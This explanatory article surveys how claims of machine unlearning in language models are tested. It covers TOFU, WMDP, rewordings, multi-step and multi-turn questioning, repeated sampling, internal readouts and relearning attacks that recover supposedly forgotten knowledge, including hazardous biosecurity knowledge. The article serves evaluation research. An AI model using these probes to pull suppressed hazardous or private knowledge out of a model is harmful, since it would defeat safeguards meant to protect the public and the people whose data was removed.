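# Coverage of forgetting tests: how many kinds of probe a claim of machine unlearning needs

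## What a forgetting claim says and how it is tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace the idea back more than two decades to "decremental learning" for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. They write that policymakers took it up around 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

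A model does not store each training document as a separate record that can be deleted, as a database does. Training spreads the effect of each document over millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can identify which ones carry a given fact. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to remove it from the training data and train a new model. Early researchers developed schemes that require less retraining. One of these, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each, and retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the deleted item. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that such schemes generally fail at the scale of current language models, where even partial retraining takes too much computation.

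Developers try to remove knowledge from a large language model by adjusting the finished model. They pick a forget set (the data or facts to remove) and a retain set (those to keep), then run further training or editing. They then make a forgetting claim, which is that the model no longer has the chosen knowledge or no longer gives access to it. Developers use "forgetting" to mean at least three different things, and how to test the claim depends on which one they mean.

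### Three purposes, three claims

The first forgetting claims concerned personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that companies delete data about them. Machine-learning researchers often take it to also cover models trained on that data, though Bogen and colleagues describe this reading as still open to debate. Someone who invokes the right wants their records removed from the training, so the corresponding claim is that the model behaves like one that never learned from those records.

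Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define this formally. Training on the data D without the forget set F is partly random, so it can yield many slightly different models, which form a distribution. Unlearning is exact if its results follow that distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a stated tolerance. Researchers may measure the distance in weights or in behaviour, but they must always measure from a model trained without F. This reference model shows what real absence of the knowledge looks like.

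Copyright disputes depend largely on a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues note that US courts accepted intermediate copies as fair use in the closest past cases, but that a court is less likely to excuse an output substantially similar to the original work. A developer who wants to avoid such outputs can make the more modest claim that the model does not produce the protected text in ordinary use.

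For hazardous knowledge, the developer has to make a stronger claim, that nobody can get the knowledge out, because determined attackers will try. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that refusal training is a weak safeguard because attackers find ways around it, and that an unlearned model is safer because an attacker who succeeds still finds nothing to extract. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can achieve this in general, because a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. They consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable data points.

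A forgetting claim does not always match the purpose of the unlearning. A person may care only that a chatbot never prints their phone number, while a company whose data a rival used without permission may care about much more than whether the model repeats it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on another firm's worked mathematical reasoning. After "unlearning", it refuses to reproduce any of the solutions but still solves hard problems better than it would have without training on them. Its refusals do not resolve a complaint about the use of the data.

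A model can perfectly match one trained without the forget set and still produce what someone hoped to keep out of it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. It may also infer a person's state of health from data about similar people plus a few details in the user's question. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, roughly ranks the three claims from behavioural suppression under standard prompts, through weakening of the model's internal representations, to equivalence to a model trained without the forget set. It treats equivalence as a defence against every class of attacker, which is too strong given these examples.

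### Suppression and removal

An unlearning method can remove knowledge from a model's weights, or suppress it so that it stays in the weights but does not reach the output. Bogen and colleagues say that most methods for language models suppress knowledge, and they think these methods have more in common with alignment training than with unlearning in the original sense. Yoon and colleagues list the main kinds of suppression: lowering the probability of certain answers, scrambling the internal activations that forget-set prompts produce, overwriting a fact with a different one, training the model to reply "I don't know", and placing filters around a model without changing its weights.

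*SoK* (2025), a survey that sorts methods by whether they intend removal or suppression, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, since true removal often means changing all the parameters, scales badly and may damage the model's other abilities. Yoon and colleagues agree that not disclosing something is often enough, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for claims of equivalence to retraining and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. The usual objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference. They answer that a developer can use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, or else make the weaker claim openly. That seems right as a rule for reading claims, even if people keep using "machine unlearning" more broadly.

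Suppression can be hard to distinguish from removal because a model trained to withhold a fact and a model that lacks it may both reply "I don't know". Telling them apart requires either better questions or deeper access. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports recovering supposedly unlearned private information from output probabilities alone, without extra training or access to the model's internals.

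### The grid of probes

A probe is any test that tries to bring out the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Probes differ in two ways, one of which is the access level, meaning what the tester may see or change. With text-only access, the tester reads the model's replies, as an ordinary user does. With access to output probabilities, the tester also sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With access to internal activations, the tester sees the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to a reply. The deepest access lets the tester change the model's weights.

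The other axis is the question type: a direct question, a paraphrase, a fill-in-the-blank question, a multiple-choice question, a question in another language, a question that chains several facts, or a conversation that approaches the subject over several turns. Four access levels and seven question types give 28 cells, each representing one kind of probe.

An invented example shows how the cells differ. Suppose a developer trains a model on data that includes facts about a fictitious novelist, Teodor Halvane, such as that his father was a beekeeper. The developer then applies an unlearning method to remove everything about Halvane, and trains a reference model on the same data without the facts about him.

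| Access level | Question type | What the tester does | What a leak looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Direct | Asks what Halvane's father did for a living | The reply is "a beekeeper" |
| Text only | Paraphrase | Asks which trade the elder Halvane followed, in words the forget set never used | The reply mentions bees, although the direct question drew a blank |
| Text only | Another language | Puts the direct question in Hindi | The right trade, in Hindi |
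| Text only | Several-step | Names one of Halvane's novels and asks what its author's father sold | "Honey", which requires linking book, author, father and trade |
| Text only | Conversation | Discusses Halvane's childhood over several turns and never asks about the father's work | Hives appear in the replies unprompted |
| Output probabilities | Multiple choice | Offers beekeeper, baker, tailor and welder, and reads the probability of each | "Beekeeper" gets a clearly larger share than in the reference model, even if the written reply is a refusal |
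| Output probabilities | Gap-filling | Leaves a blank where the trade belongs and compares candidate words | "Beekeeper" beats wrong trades by more than it does in the reference model |
| Internal activations | Direct | Puts the direct question and passes the activations to an internal readout, a small classifier trained on questions about other people | The readout picks beekeeping more often than it does from the reference model's activations |
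| Weight changes | Direct | Trains the model briefly on other facts about Halvane, then repeats the direct question (a relearning test) | "Beekeeper" comes back, while the reference model after the same training still cannot supply it |

A test result is a leak only if it shows more of the forgotten knowledge than the reference model shows. A right answer alone is not enough, because a reference model rarely scores zero. On questions with four options, it will pick the right one about a quarter of the time by luck. It can also score above zero on free-text answers. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers about fictitious authors before it was trained on any facts about them, and 0.98 afterward. An unlearned model that scores 0.36 on that measure may have none of those facts left to forget. One that scores 0.05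 has probably learned to avoid the subject, so it still differs from a model that was never trained on the facts.

A probe's failure to draw out a fact also means little unless the same probe drew it out before unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that mismatches between the chosen targets and what the model knows distort measures of success, and recommends that benchmark builders check that the target was present before unlearning. The risk is clearest with questions that take several steps to answer. If the original model could never connect the novel to the honey, its later failure to do so is no evidence of forgetting.

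The cells are also large. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) splits paraphrase alone into 25 types and covers 174 pairings of language and script. Each of its 103 fine-tuned models has a matched reference model, which is feasible because the facts were introduced during a short final stage of training. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) call each route to the same information an "access path", a term that covers translations, paraphrases and attacks on the weights.

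Which rows a tester can use depends on their access. A customer of a closed model gets text and sometimes probabilities. The developer and any auditors it admits can also examine activations and weights, as can anyone once the developer publishes the weights. The rows needed also depend on the claim. A promise about what ordinary users will see needs only the text row, but tests of a promise that nobody can recover dangerous knowledge from a published model must include weight changes. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between behavioural evidence (how the model responds to inputs) and parametric evidence (what its weights or quantities derived from them reveal). They cite a model that passed under one criterion and failed under another, and they worry that a provider could show only the flattering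 result.

### TOFU and forget quality

Two benchmarks from early 2024 set the pattern for most current testing. One of them, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), tests the forgetting of personal facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, 4,000 in all. Because the authors are invented, data about them can't have been in any model's earlier training, and the experimenter controls all of the model's exposure to them. The model is trained on all 200 and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Training a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute.

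The main measure starts from the truth ratio. For each question in the forget set, the tester takes a reworded correct answer and five wrong answers in the same format. One of the paper's examples is the author Carmen Montenegro, whose genre is historical fiction; a wrong version says romance. Then:

truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) ÷ (probability of the reworded correct answer)

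Each probability is first raised to the power of one over the number of tokens in the answer, so that longer answers don't score lower just because of their length. The rewording matters because a model trained on one exact sentence may give that sentence a high probability for its wording alone. Suppose the adjusted probabilities are 0.06 on average for the wrong answers and 0.60 for the right one. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.1, which means the model favors the right answer. A ratio near 1 means it favors neither.

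Forget quality comes from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the full set of these ratios from the unlearned model with the full set from the reference model. For each model, the tester plots the share of questions whose truth ratio falls below each possible value, then finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves. Forget quality is the p-value for this gap, which is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. A high value means the test finds no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. As a check, they compared a model trained on all the authors with a reference model on the 10% forget set and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

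This measure is well built because it rewards matching the reference model and gives no credit for merely scoring low, but it has two weaknesses. First, the p-value depends on the number of questions. By the standard calculation, a largest gap of 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.99 on the 40 questions of the smallest forget set and about 0.04 on the 400 of the largest, so the same distance from the reference counts as near-perfect forgetting in one case and failure in the other. Second, a broken model can pass. A model that produces gibberish assigns equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios may resemble those of the reference model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Because it is a harmonic mean, model utility falls sharply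 if any one score does.

The first four methods tested all failed. On the 1% forget set, none reached a forget quality above 0.05, even with twice the usual number of training passes. On the larger sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but by then the models were unusable; one answer about an author's career trailed off into "running running running". Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% set.

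Later papers do not all apply the same standard. Lizzo and Heck give the TOFU criterion as a p-value above 0.1. Of the seven methods they compare on three models, only their own passes at that threshold. At the original threshold of 0.05, FLAT also passes on all three models, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.08. Yoon and colleagues identify a more serious departure in several papers, which use TOFU's questions but drop the reference model. These papers count only failures to reproduce the answer, so they test whether a model withholds it rather than whether the model matches its reference.

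### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests for hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The results below come from another version of the paper, which counts 4,157 questions and uses the name CUT for its unlearning method, which later papers call RMU. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues chose knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the hazardous material. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The model's answer is the option letter to which it gives the highest probability.

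Before unlearning, the open model Zephyr-7B answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions and 42.9% of the cybersecurity questions correctly. Afterwards it scored 29.3% and 24.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. To look beyond this one question format, Li and colleagues trained readouts of the model's internal activations on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was only slightly above chance. They also set aside 122 biosecurity questions too sensitive to publish and found that scores on these moved with scores on the public ones, which supports using the public questions as a proxy. Scores in the neighbouring subjects of introductory virology and computer security dropped heavily.

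WMDP lacks a reference model and uses chance accuracy, 25%, as a doubtful substitute. A model that had never read a hazardous paper but knew ordinary biology might well score above 25% on questions about the precursors and neighbours of hazardous knowledge, so a fall to chance may put a model below the score it would have had without ever learning the material. The fall may equally mean that the model has lost little more than the ability to pick the right letter. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while Yoon and colleagues interpret the same score as a measure of suppressed capability.

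Both benchmarks remain standard. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP accuracy to measure forgetting of hazardous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares 12 recent methods on TOFU, WMDP and *MUSE* (2024), a six-part evaluation built on books and news.

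On the grid, forget quality is in the cell for output probabilities and direct questions, and WMDP accuracy is in the cell for output probabilities and multiple choice. A developer who reports both has tried two of the 28 kinds of probe. Coverage is the extent to which a set of tests has tried the different ways to reach the knowledge. It is still an open question which cells, and how many, must show no sign of the knowledge before anyone should trust the claim.

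Researchers disagree about how many kinds of probe an unlearning claim needs, and they take four positions. Some want many question types, because a model can fail a question in one wording and answer it in another. Others want tests of activations and weights, because outputs alone cannot show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. A third group prefers a short standard suite, which keeps methods comparable and limits false alarms, where a probe indicates a leak although the knowledge is absent. A fourth group holds that no set of tests can settle the claim, because an untried probe may still recover the knowledge.

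## The case for asking in many different ways

Unlearning methods usually train on only a few of the many ways to ask about a fact. The developer supplies a list of questions and answers, and the method makes each answer less likely after its question. If the tester uses the same list, a low score may show only that the method worked on the listed questions. TOFU has this weakness because methods train on its forget-set questions, and testers then compute forget quality on the same questions, rewording only the answers.

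Thaker, Hu and colleagues made this case early in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024). They made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks and found that supposedly unlearned information came back, or that the model had lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep than the original benchmark indicated. The results changed most when the new questions linked information to be forgotten with information to be kept, even loosely, such as by asking about both at once. They also argued that benchmarks define the target of unlearning vaguely, which makes it easy to design methods that overfit to the known test questions.

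The practical argument is that people rarely phrase questions the way a benchmark does. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the author of the book whose main character is Katniss Everdeen, without naming *The Hunger Games*. A regulator, or a person whose data the model has learned, cares whether the information comes out, whatever the wording. On this view, a developer should test with many question types and keep most of them out of the unlearning process.

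### Rewording, reversing and filling gaps

A researcher can check whether forgetting carries over from one question type to another by unlearning with one type and testing with the rest. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) did this in *GONE* with facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. They had a language model turn each fact into a direct question, two paraphrases, a reversed question, and several questions that require two or three linked facts. For example, the reverse of "Which city is the capital of France?" is "Which country has Paris as its capital?" They also wrote gap-filling versions. They kept only questions that the model being tested could answer before unlearning, and they report that the unlearning methods trained only on direct questions.

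The score is one minus the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order, so 1 means it reproduced none of them. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the forget-set answers less likely, scored 0.985 on direct questions with Mistral-7B but 0.322 on reversed ones. The model had scored 0.364 on reversed questions before unlearning, so it could answer them at least as well afterwards. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a related but more stable method that treats the forget-set answers as examples to avoid, left a similar gap in Llama-3-8B, scoring 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on multi-step questions and 0.209 on reversed ones.

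Paraphrases added much less. In the question-and-answer runs, the paraphrase score was within about 0.05 of the direct score across eight methods and both models. This is probably because a paraphrase has the same answer, which the method has already made less likely, while a reversed question has a different answer that the method did not target. However, these paraphrases were mild and in one language, and *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* covers a far wider range of rewordings.

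Gap-filling results mostly matched those from direct questions, with some exceptions. AlphaEdit, a method for editing individual facts, scored 0.831 on direct questions to Mistral and 0.599 on the corresponding gap-filling questions.

The results also contain two warnings for anyone who reads a high score as success:

- Mistral already scored 0.582 on several-step questions before unlearning, which means that it reproduced less than half of the answers' words. A later score of 0.998 shows less forgetting than it seems to.
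- A method called ICU, which instructs the model in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten, scored 1.000 on Llama's direct questions and 0.950 on several-step ones. It also made the model refuse about 72% of the time and cut its score on unrelated facts from 0.728 to 0.273.

A model that refuses nearly every question will pass any forgetting test, however broad, so the questions about what the model should retain need to be as varied as the questions about what it should forget.

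### Questions that take several steps

Several-step questions have drawn the most attention, because they are natural to ask and hard to list in advance. Shah and colleagues generate them from the model's own replies. Before unlearning, they ask the model about a person, then about the people and things named in its replies, and so on. Each fact becomes a link in a graph, and each path through the graph can become a question. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" follows one link, from the book to Stephen King, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" follows two.

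One test used the famous people in RWKU, an unlearning benchmark about real individuals, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12 unlearning methods. Averaged over the methods, the unlearned models still answered 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions correctly. The rise appeared for all 12 methods. The original model's accuracy fell from 98.6% on one-step questions to 84.1% on three-step questions, so the unlearned models kept about a fifth of the original accuracy on one-step questions and about two fifths on three-step questions. Replacing an intermediate name with an alias, such as "Stephen Edwin King" for "Stephen King", raised accuracy on two-step questions by a further 2.4 percentage points.

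To look for a cause, Shah and colleagues translated the model's internal activations into words layer by layer. On a direct question, the model identified the author mainly in its middle layers. On a two-step question, it identified the book in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. Their plausible but tentative explanation is that unlearning disrupts the usual route to the fact and leaves this second route working.

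These figures have no reference model for comparison, because nobody has a copy of Llama that was never trained on text about Stephen King. Some of the rise from one step to three could come from better guesses, since a long chain may end in something easy to guess, such as a country or a profession. The new questions also changed the ranking of methods little. The new ranking correlated at 0.87 with the one from RWKU's own forgetting measure, so the main effect was to show that all the methods produced less forgetting than had appeared.

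A several-step question need not be a chain. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, sort such questions into six logical structures:

- following a chain of facts
- applying a general rule to a particular case
- transferring a property to the same thing under another name
- finding what satisfies two conditions at once
- eliminating alternatives until one is left
- reasoning back from a consequence that fails to hold

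They tested six unlearning methods on three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Their "forget quality", unlike TOFU's, is the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed, so 100 means complete forgetting, 0 means none, and a negative number means accuracy went up. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of model and method. RMU, the method from the WMDP paper, scrambles internal activations, and PALU makes the model less certain about the first words of an answer.

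| Model and method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Reasoning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, PALU | 80.4 | 67.4 | 79.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent | 17.6 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 55.5 |

PALU on Qwen3-14B is the clearest case for varied questions. A tester would conclude from direct questions that four fifths of the knowledge had gone, but would find no forgetting with questions that required reasoning back from a failed consequence. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the model kept a larger share of its original accuracy on at least one other question structure than on direct questions.

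But multi-step questions revealed more retained knowledge than direct ones in only 62 of 108 comparisons across all six structures. Chains, the structure most earlier benchmarks use, showed more forgetting than direct questions in 8 of the 18 combinations. Which structure revealed the most retained knowledge depended on the method and the model, so a developer can't assume that chain questions represent indirect questions in general.

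The negative scores also need careful interpretation. On Llama, one method raised accuracy on rule-and-case questions by more than half. Unlearning can hardly have taught the model those facts, so the scores must partly reflect other factors, such as how the model reasons or how willing it is to commit to an answer. The results also lack a reference model that never learned the facts. Such a model may still get some elimination questions right by reasoning well about the alternatives.

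A model may also be able to infer a fact it was supposed to forget from facts it has kept. Wei, Niu and colleagues examine this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (NeurIPS 2025). According to Dahal and colleagues, the paper applies unlearning to facts from YAGO3-10, another public knowledge graph, accounts for the model's confidence in its answers, and uses a second language model to judge how much memory remains. The judge can consider the surrounding facts as well as the target fact. A model that never learned the target might make the same inference, so the result could be a false alarm. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) extends the argument from questions to text, and tests models on passages that are close in meaning to the forget set but outside it.

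### Conversation

Most benchmarks score one reply to one question, but chatbot users push back, ask again and change the subject. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, used unlearning to remove WMDP's biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-Beta, then tested what happened after a second turn. Their unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with two kinds of extra training to protect general ability, as well as RMU.

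In one test, the model was told when its first answer was wrong and could not choose the same option again. Guessing among four options would score 50% over the two attempts, with 25% right at first and a third of the remaining 75% right on the second try. The gradient-ascent and NPO models reached between 63% and 76%. Llama after plain gradient ascent went from 25.0% to 75.7%, choosing correctly among the three remaining options on 67.5% of the questions it had first got wrong.

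In a second test, Pan and Wang asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it had been right, so chance accuracy stayed at 25%. The accuracy of the Llama versions with gradient ascent or NPO rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The Zephyr versions ranged from 25% to 37%.

So a single-turn score of 25% didn't mean that the knowledge was gone. Results on the general test MMLU gave another reason to doubt it. Llama after gradient ascent scored 24.8% on MMLU, down from 57.4%. It had lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on almost anything, so its low biosecurity score was weak evidence that it had forgotten biosecurity. RMU was the only method that kept MMLU scores near their original level, and it held up much better under further questioning. Llama after RMU scored 53.8% with the wrong option barred, compared with about 51% for guessing, and stayed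 at 26.8% when asked to reconsider. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity more than forgetting, because the model changed its answer only 17.6% of the time after being told it was wrong.

They also tried ordinary conversation before the test question, on related or unrelated subjects and with or without multiple choice. The effects were small. No gradient-ascent or NPO model rose above about 35%, and on Llama even a conversation about sociology raised most scores by several points. The original Llama also improved after a conversation, so part of the gain was unrelated to unlearning.

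The most striking result of the conversations was the damage to retained knowledge. Llama with RMU fell from 55.2% to 23.0% on MMLU after a conversation that included biosecurity questions. A user who had raised the forbidden subject would then have had an assistant that was nearly useless for everything else. A test of isolated questions would not have revealed this damage.

### Asking the same question many times

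A deployed chatbot usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different replies. Benchmarks usually take the most likely word every time (greedy decoding) because the result is repeatable. If unlearning has moved the right answer from most likely to second most likely, users will still sometimes see it, even though a greedy test always misses it.

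Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this by drawing many replies to the same question. They score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, and define

leak@k = the expected value of the highest score among k independently drawn replies

The formula is simplest when each reply either leaks or does not. If each reply leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak among k replies is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that leaks in 2% of its replies looks nearly clean in a test of one reply per question. Over 32 replies, the chance of at least one leak is about 48%, and over 128 it is about 92%.

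Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 replies to each question and count those that leak. They then estimate the probability that a random batch of k replies includes at least one leak. If c of n replies leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b replies from a. Because the estimate uses all 200 replies, it varies less from run to run than the result of a single batch.

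RULE is an unlearning method that repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaks it finds to the forget set. The paper that introduced it ran tests on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B and the 20 authors in TOFU's largest forget set. A classifier judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. These are some of the averages when the sampler could choose any word.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Difference from the reference at 128 |
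|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | +0.264 |
| Reference, never trained on these authors | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | +0.123 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −0.020 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.070 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | −0.581 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail, since their scores climb steeply as the number of replies grows. But a climbing score alone doesn't show that a method failed, because the score of a model that never saw the facts (the reference row) also climbs, reaching 0.622. With 128 attempts, that model has many chances to guess the right genre or birthplace. In one of their examples, from the news part of MUSE, a Polish bus route numbered 666 was renumbered 669. The model trained without the article gave the right number in one of its 64 replies.

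NPO leaks when measured against the reference, and the gap grows from 0.04 with one reply to 0.12 with 128 replies. LoUK and BLUR-NPO show no excess on average, although an average can hide leaks on particular questions. RULE scores far below the reference, so it has trained the model to avoid answers that an ignorant model would sometimes guess.

Repeated sampling is still worth adding to a test because it takes little extra work and requires access only to the model's text output. It matters most when a single leak would do harm, as with a home address. The size of the effect depends on how the developer sets up the sampler. On TOFU, drawing more replies hardly increased leakage when the sampler could choose only among the most likely words.

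Sampling can also be combined with other question types. Qian and colleagues repeatedly sampled replies to questions that their unlearned models had failed. In 14 of their 18 combinations of model and method, this recovered a larger share of the answers to multi-step questions than to direct ones. For Llama after gradient ascent, it recovered 56.3% of the multi-step answers and 42.4% of the direct ones. A tester who tries each variation separately may miss leaks that appear only when they are combined.

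### How the tester scores the answers

Varied questions are of little use if the scoring recognises only one wording of the answer. Many benchmarks count overlapping words. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a model is asked which sport Hope Solo played as goalkeeper. The stored answer is "association football", so the reply "soccer" gets no credit under exact matching. Asked who the prison Azkaban holds in the Harry Potter books, a model might say witches and wizards who have committed crimes. The stored answer is "magical criminals", so the word-overlap score is only about 0.12. In an unlearning test, both replies would count as successful forgetting.

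Unlearning can make rewordings of the targeted answer more common. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) examines which replies become more likely when a method such as gradient ascent lowers the probability of a particular answer. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so others have to rise. These are often replies that were already likely, including rewordings of the same answer. The exact sentence then disappears from the output but its meaning remains, so the unlearning looks successful when measured by word overlap.

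Word overlap can also overstate what a model remembers. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words carry the secret. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a reply can repeat most of the sentence, get the fact wrong and still score high. They also point out that a model may pick the wrong letter on WMDP and then reveal the hazardous knowledge in its explanation. So they had a classifier or another language model judge the meaning of most replies. Such judges make mistakes too, but a tester can check a sample of their decisions by hand.

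This limits how far we can trust some of the results on question types. Dahal and colleagues score forgetting by word overlap, so their perfect scores show that the expected words did not appear, but the model could still have given the same answer in other words.

### Counting the facts that a test leaves out

A test can include every question type and still ask about only a few of the facts in the forget set. This is easy to avoid when the forget set covers a small number of invented authors, but harder when it is a collection of novels or a year of news, because nobody has a list of the facts in it. Benchmark builders usually have a language model write questions from passages, which leaves them with no record of what the questions missed.

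Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, propose to make the list first. Their system, LUCID, works in three stages:

1. It extracts facts from the forget set and the retain set, each in the form of two things and the relation between them, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School".
2. It removes from the forget list every fact that also appears in the retain list, since the model is supposed to keep those.
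3. It gives each remaining fact, along with the passage it came from, to a language model that writes questions about it.

Once the text is split into facts, a tester can count the ones a test misses. Jiang and colleagues did this for the news and book sections of MUSE, extracting 24,763 facts from the news to be forgotten and 41,123 from the books. Removing facts shared with the retain set left 16,912 for news and 27,254 for books, from which they generated about 70,000 and 112,000 questions.

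A fact counted as covered if one of MUSE's original questions mentioned both of the things the fact connects. By this generous standard, the questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts. Among the facts the model was actually supposed to forget, coverage was 0.60% for news and 1.74% for books. Most of the book facts that the questions covered were also in the retain set, so a correct answer about them was not a failure of unlearning.

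The wider test made several methods look worse. One version of NPO reduced the number of exactly correct answers from 25 to 0 on MUSE's own book questions, and from 4,729 to 1,435 on LUCID's. Another version cut the MUSE count from 25 to 4, a drop of 84%, but the LUCID count fell by only 27%. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that they found roughly a thousand times as many remembered items as MUSE did, but they also asked hundreds of times as many questions. The difference between the percentage drops is better evidence that a small test can exaggerate forgetting.

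There are reasons to discount even these figures. When Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand, only 76% of the facts from the news and 61% of those from the books correctly represented the text, so the coverage percentages are rough. The system removes facts that appear in the retain set, but not facts the model could have learned elsewhere. One of their examples of retained knowledge is the year Orkney became part of Scotland, which a model could know without having read the news article. The comparison includes no model trained without the forget set, so it can't show how many of the remaining correct answers are leaks.

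The graph that Shah and colleagues build has a different limitation. They draw it from the model's own replies, so it includes only what the model will say when asked in fairly ordinary ways. It reproduced about 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's without copying either benchmark. Building a graph took 228 to 1,942 model calls per person, but a tester can reuse it for every unlearning method. They admit that the approach works poorly for specialist subjects such as those in WMDP, because models struggle to describe consistently what they know about them. A graph drawn from documents does not depend on the model's replies, but it requires access to the forget set, which an outside auditor may not have.

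### What the answers cannot reveal

The results above are enough reason to distrust an unlearning claim based only on direct questions. But varying the questions still tests only the model's outputs, and a method can keep the targeted knowledge out of those outputs without removing any of it from the model.

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, the two methods that left the fewest correct answers, averaged over one, two and three steps, both leave the original model's weights unchanged. The best, ULD, from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts that model's output scores from the original's. The second best only adds instructions to the prompt. In both cases the original model still contains everything it learned, and anyone who obtains it without the second model or the instructions can question it directly. More kinds of question might have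 exposed more leaks from these two methods, but even a perfect score would not have shown that the original model had forgotten anything.

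## The case for testing inside the model as well as at its outputs

Each question tests one route to a piece of knowledge, so a failure to answer shows only that this route did not work. All the routes depend on the same weights. If those weights still contain the fact that Teodor Halvane's father was a beekeeper, an untested route may reach it, such as a new wording, another language or a short round of further training. People who take this view therefore think that testing inside the model gives better evidence than asking another hundred questions.

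Each question that fails to bring out a fact rules out one route to it, but the number of possible routes has no limit, so output tests alone can't show that the fact is gone. Good evidence that the weights still hold the fact refutes a claim of removal, even if the tester doesn't know which question would bring it out. Such evidence doesn't refute the more modest claim that ordinary users will not see the fact, so the argument for testing inside the model is strongest where a developer says that knowledge is gone, or publishes the weights.

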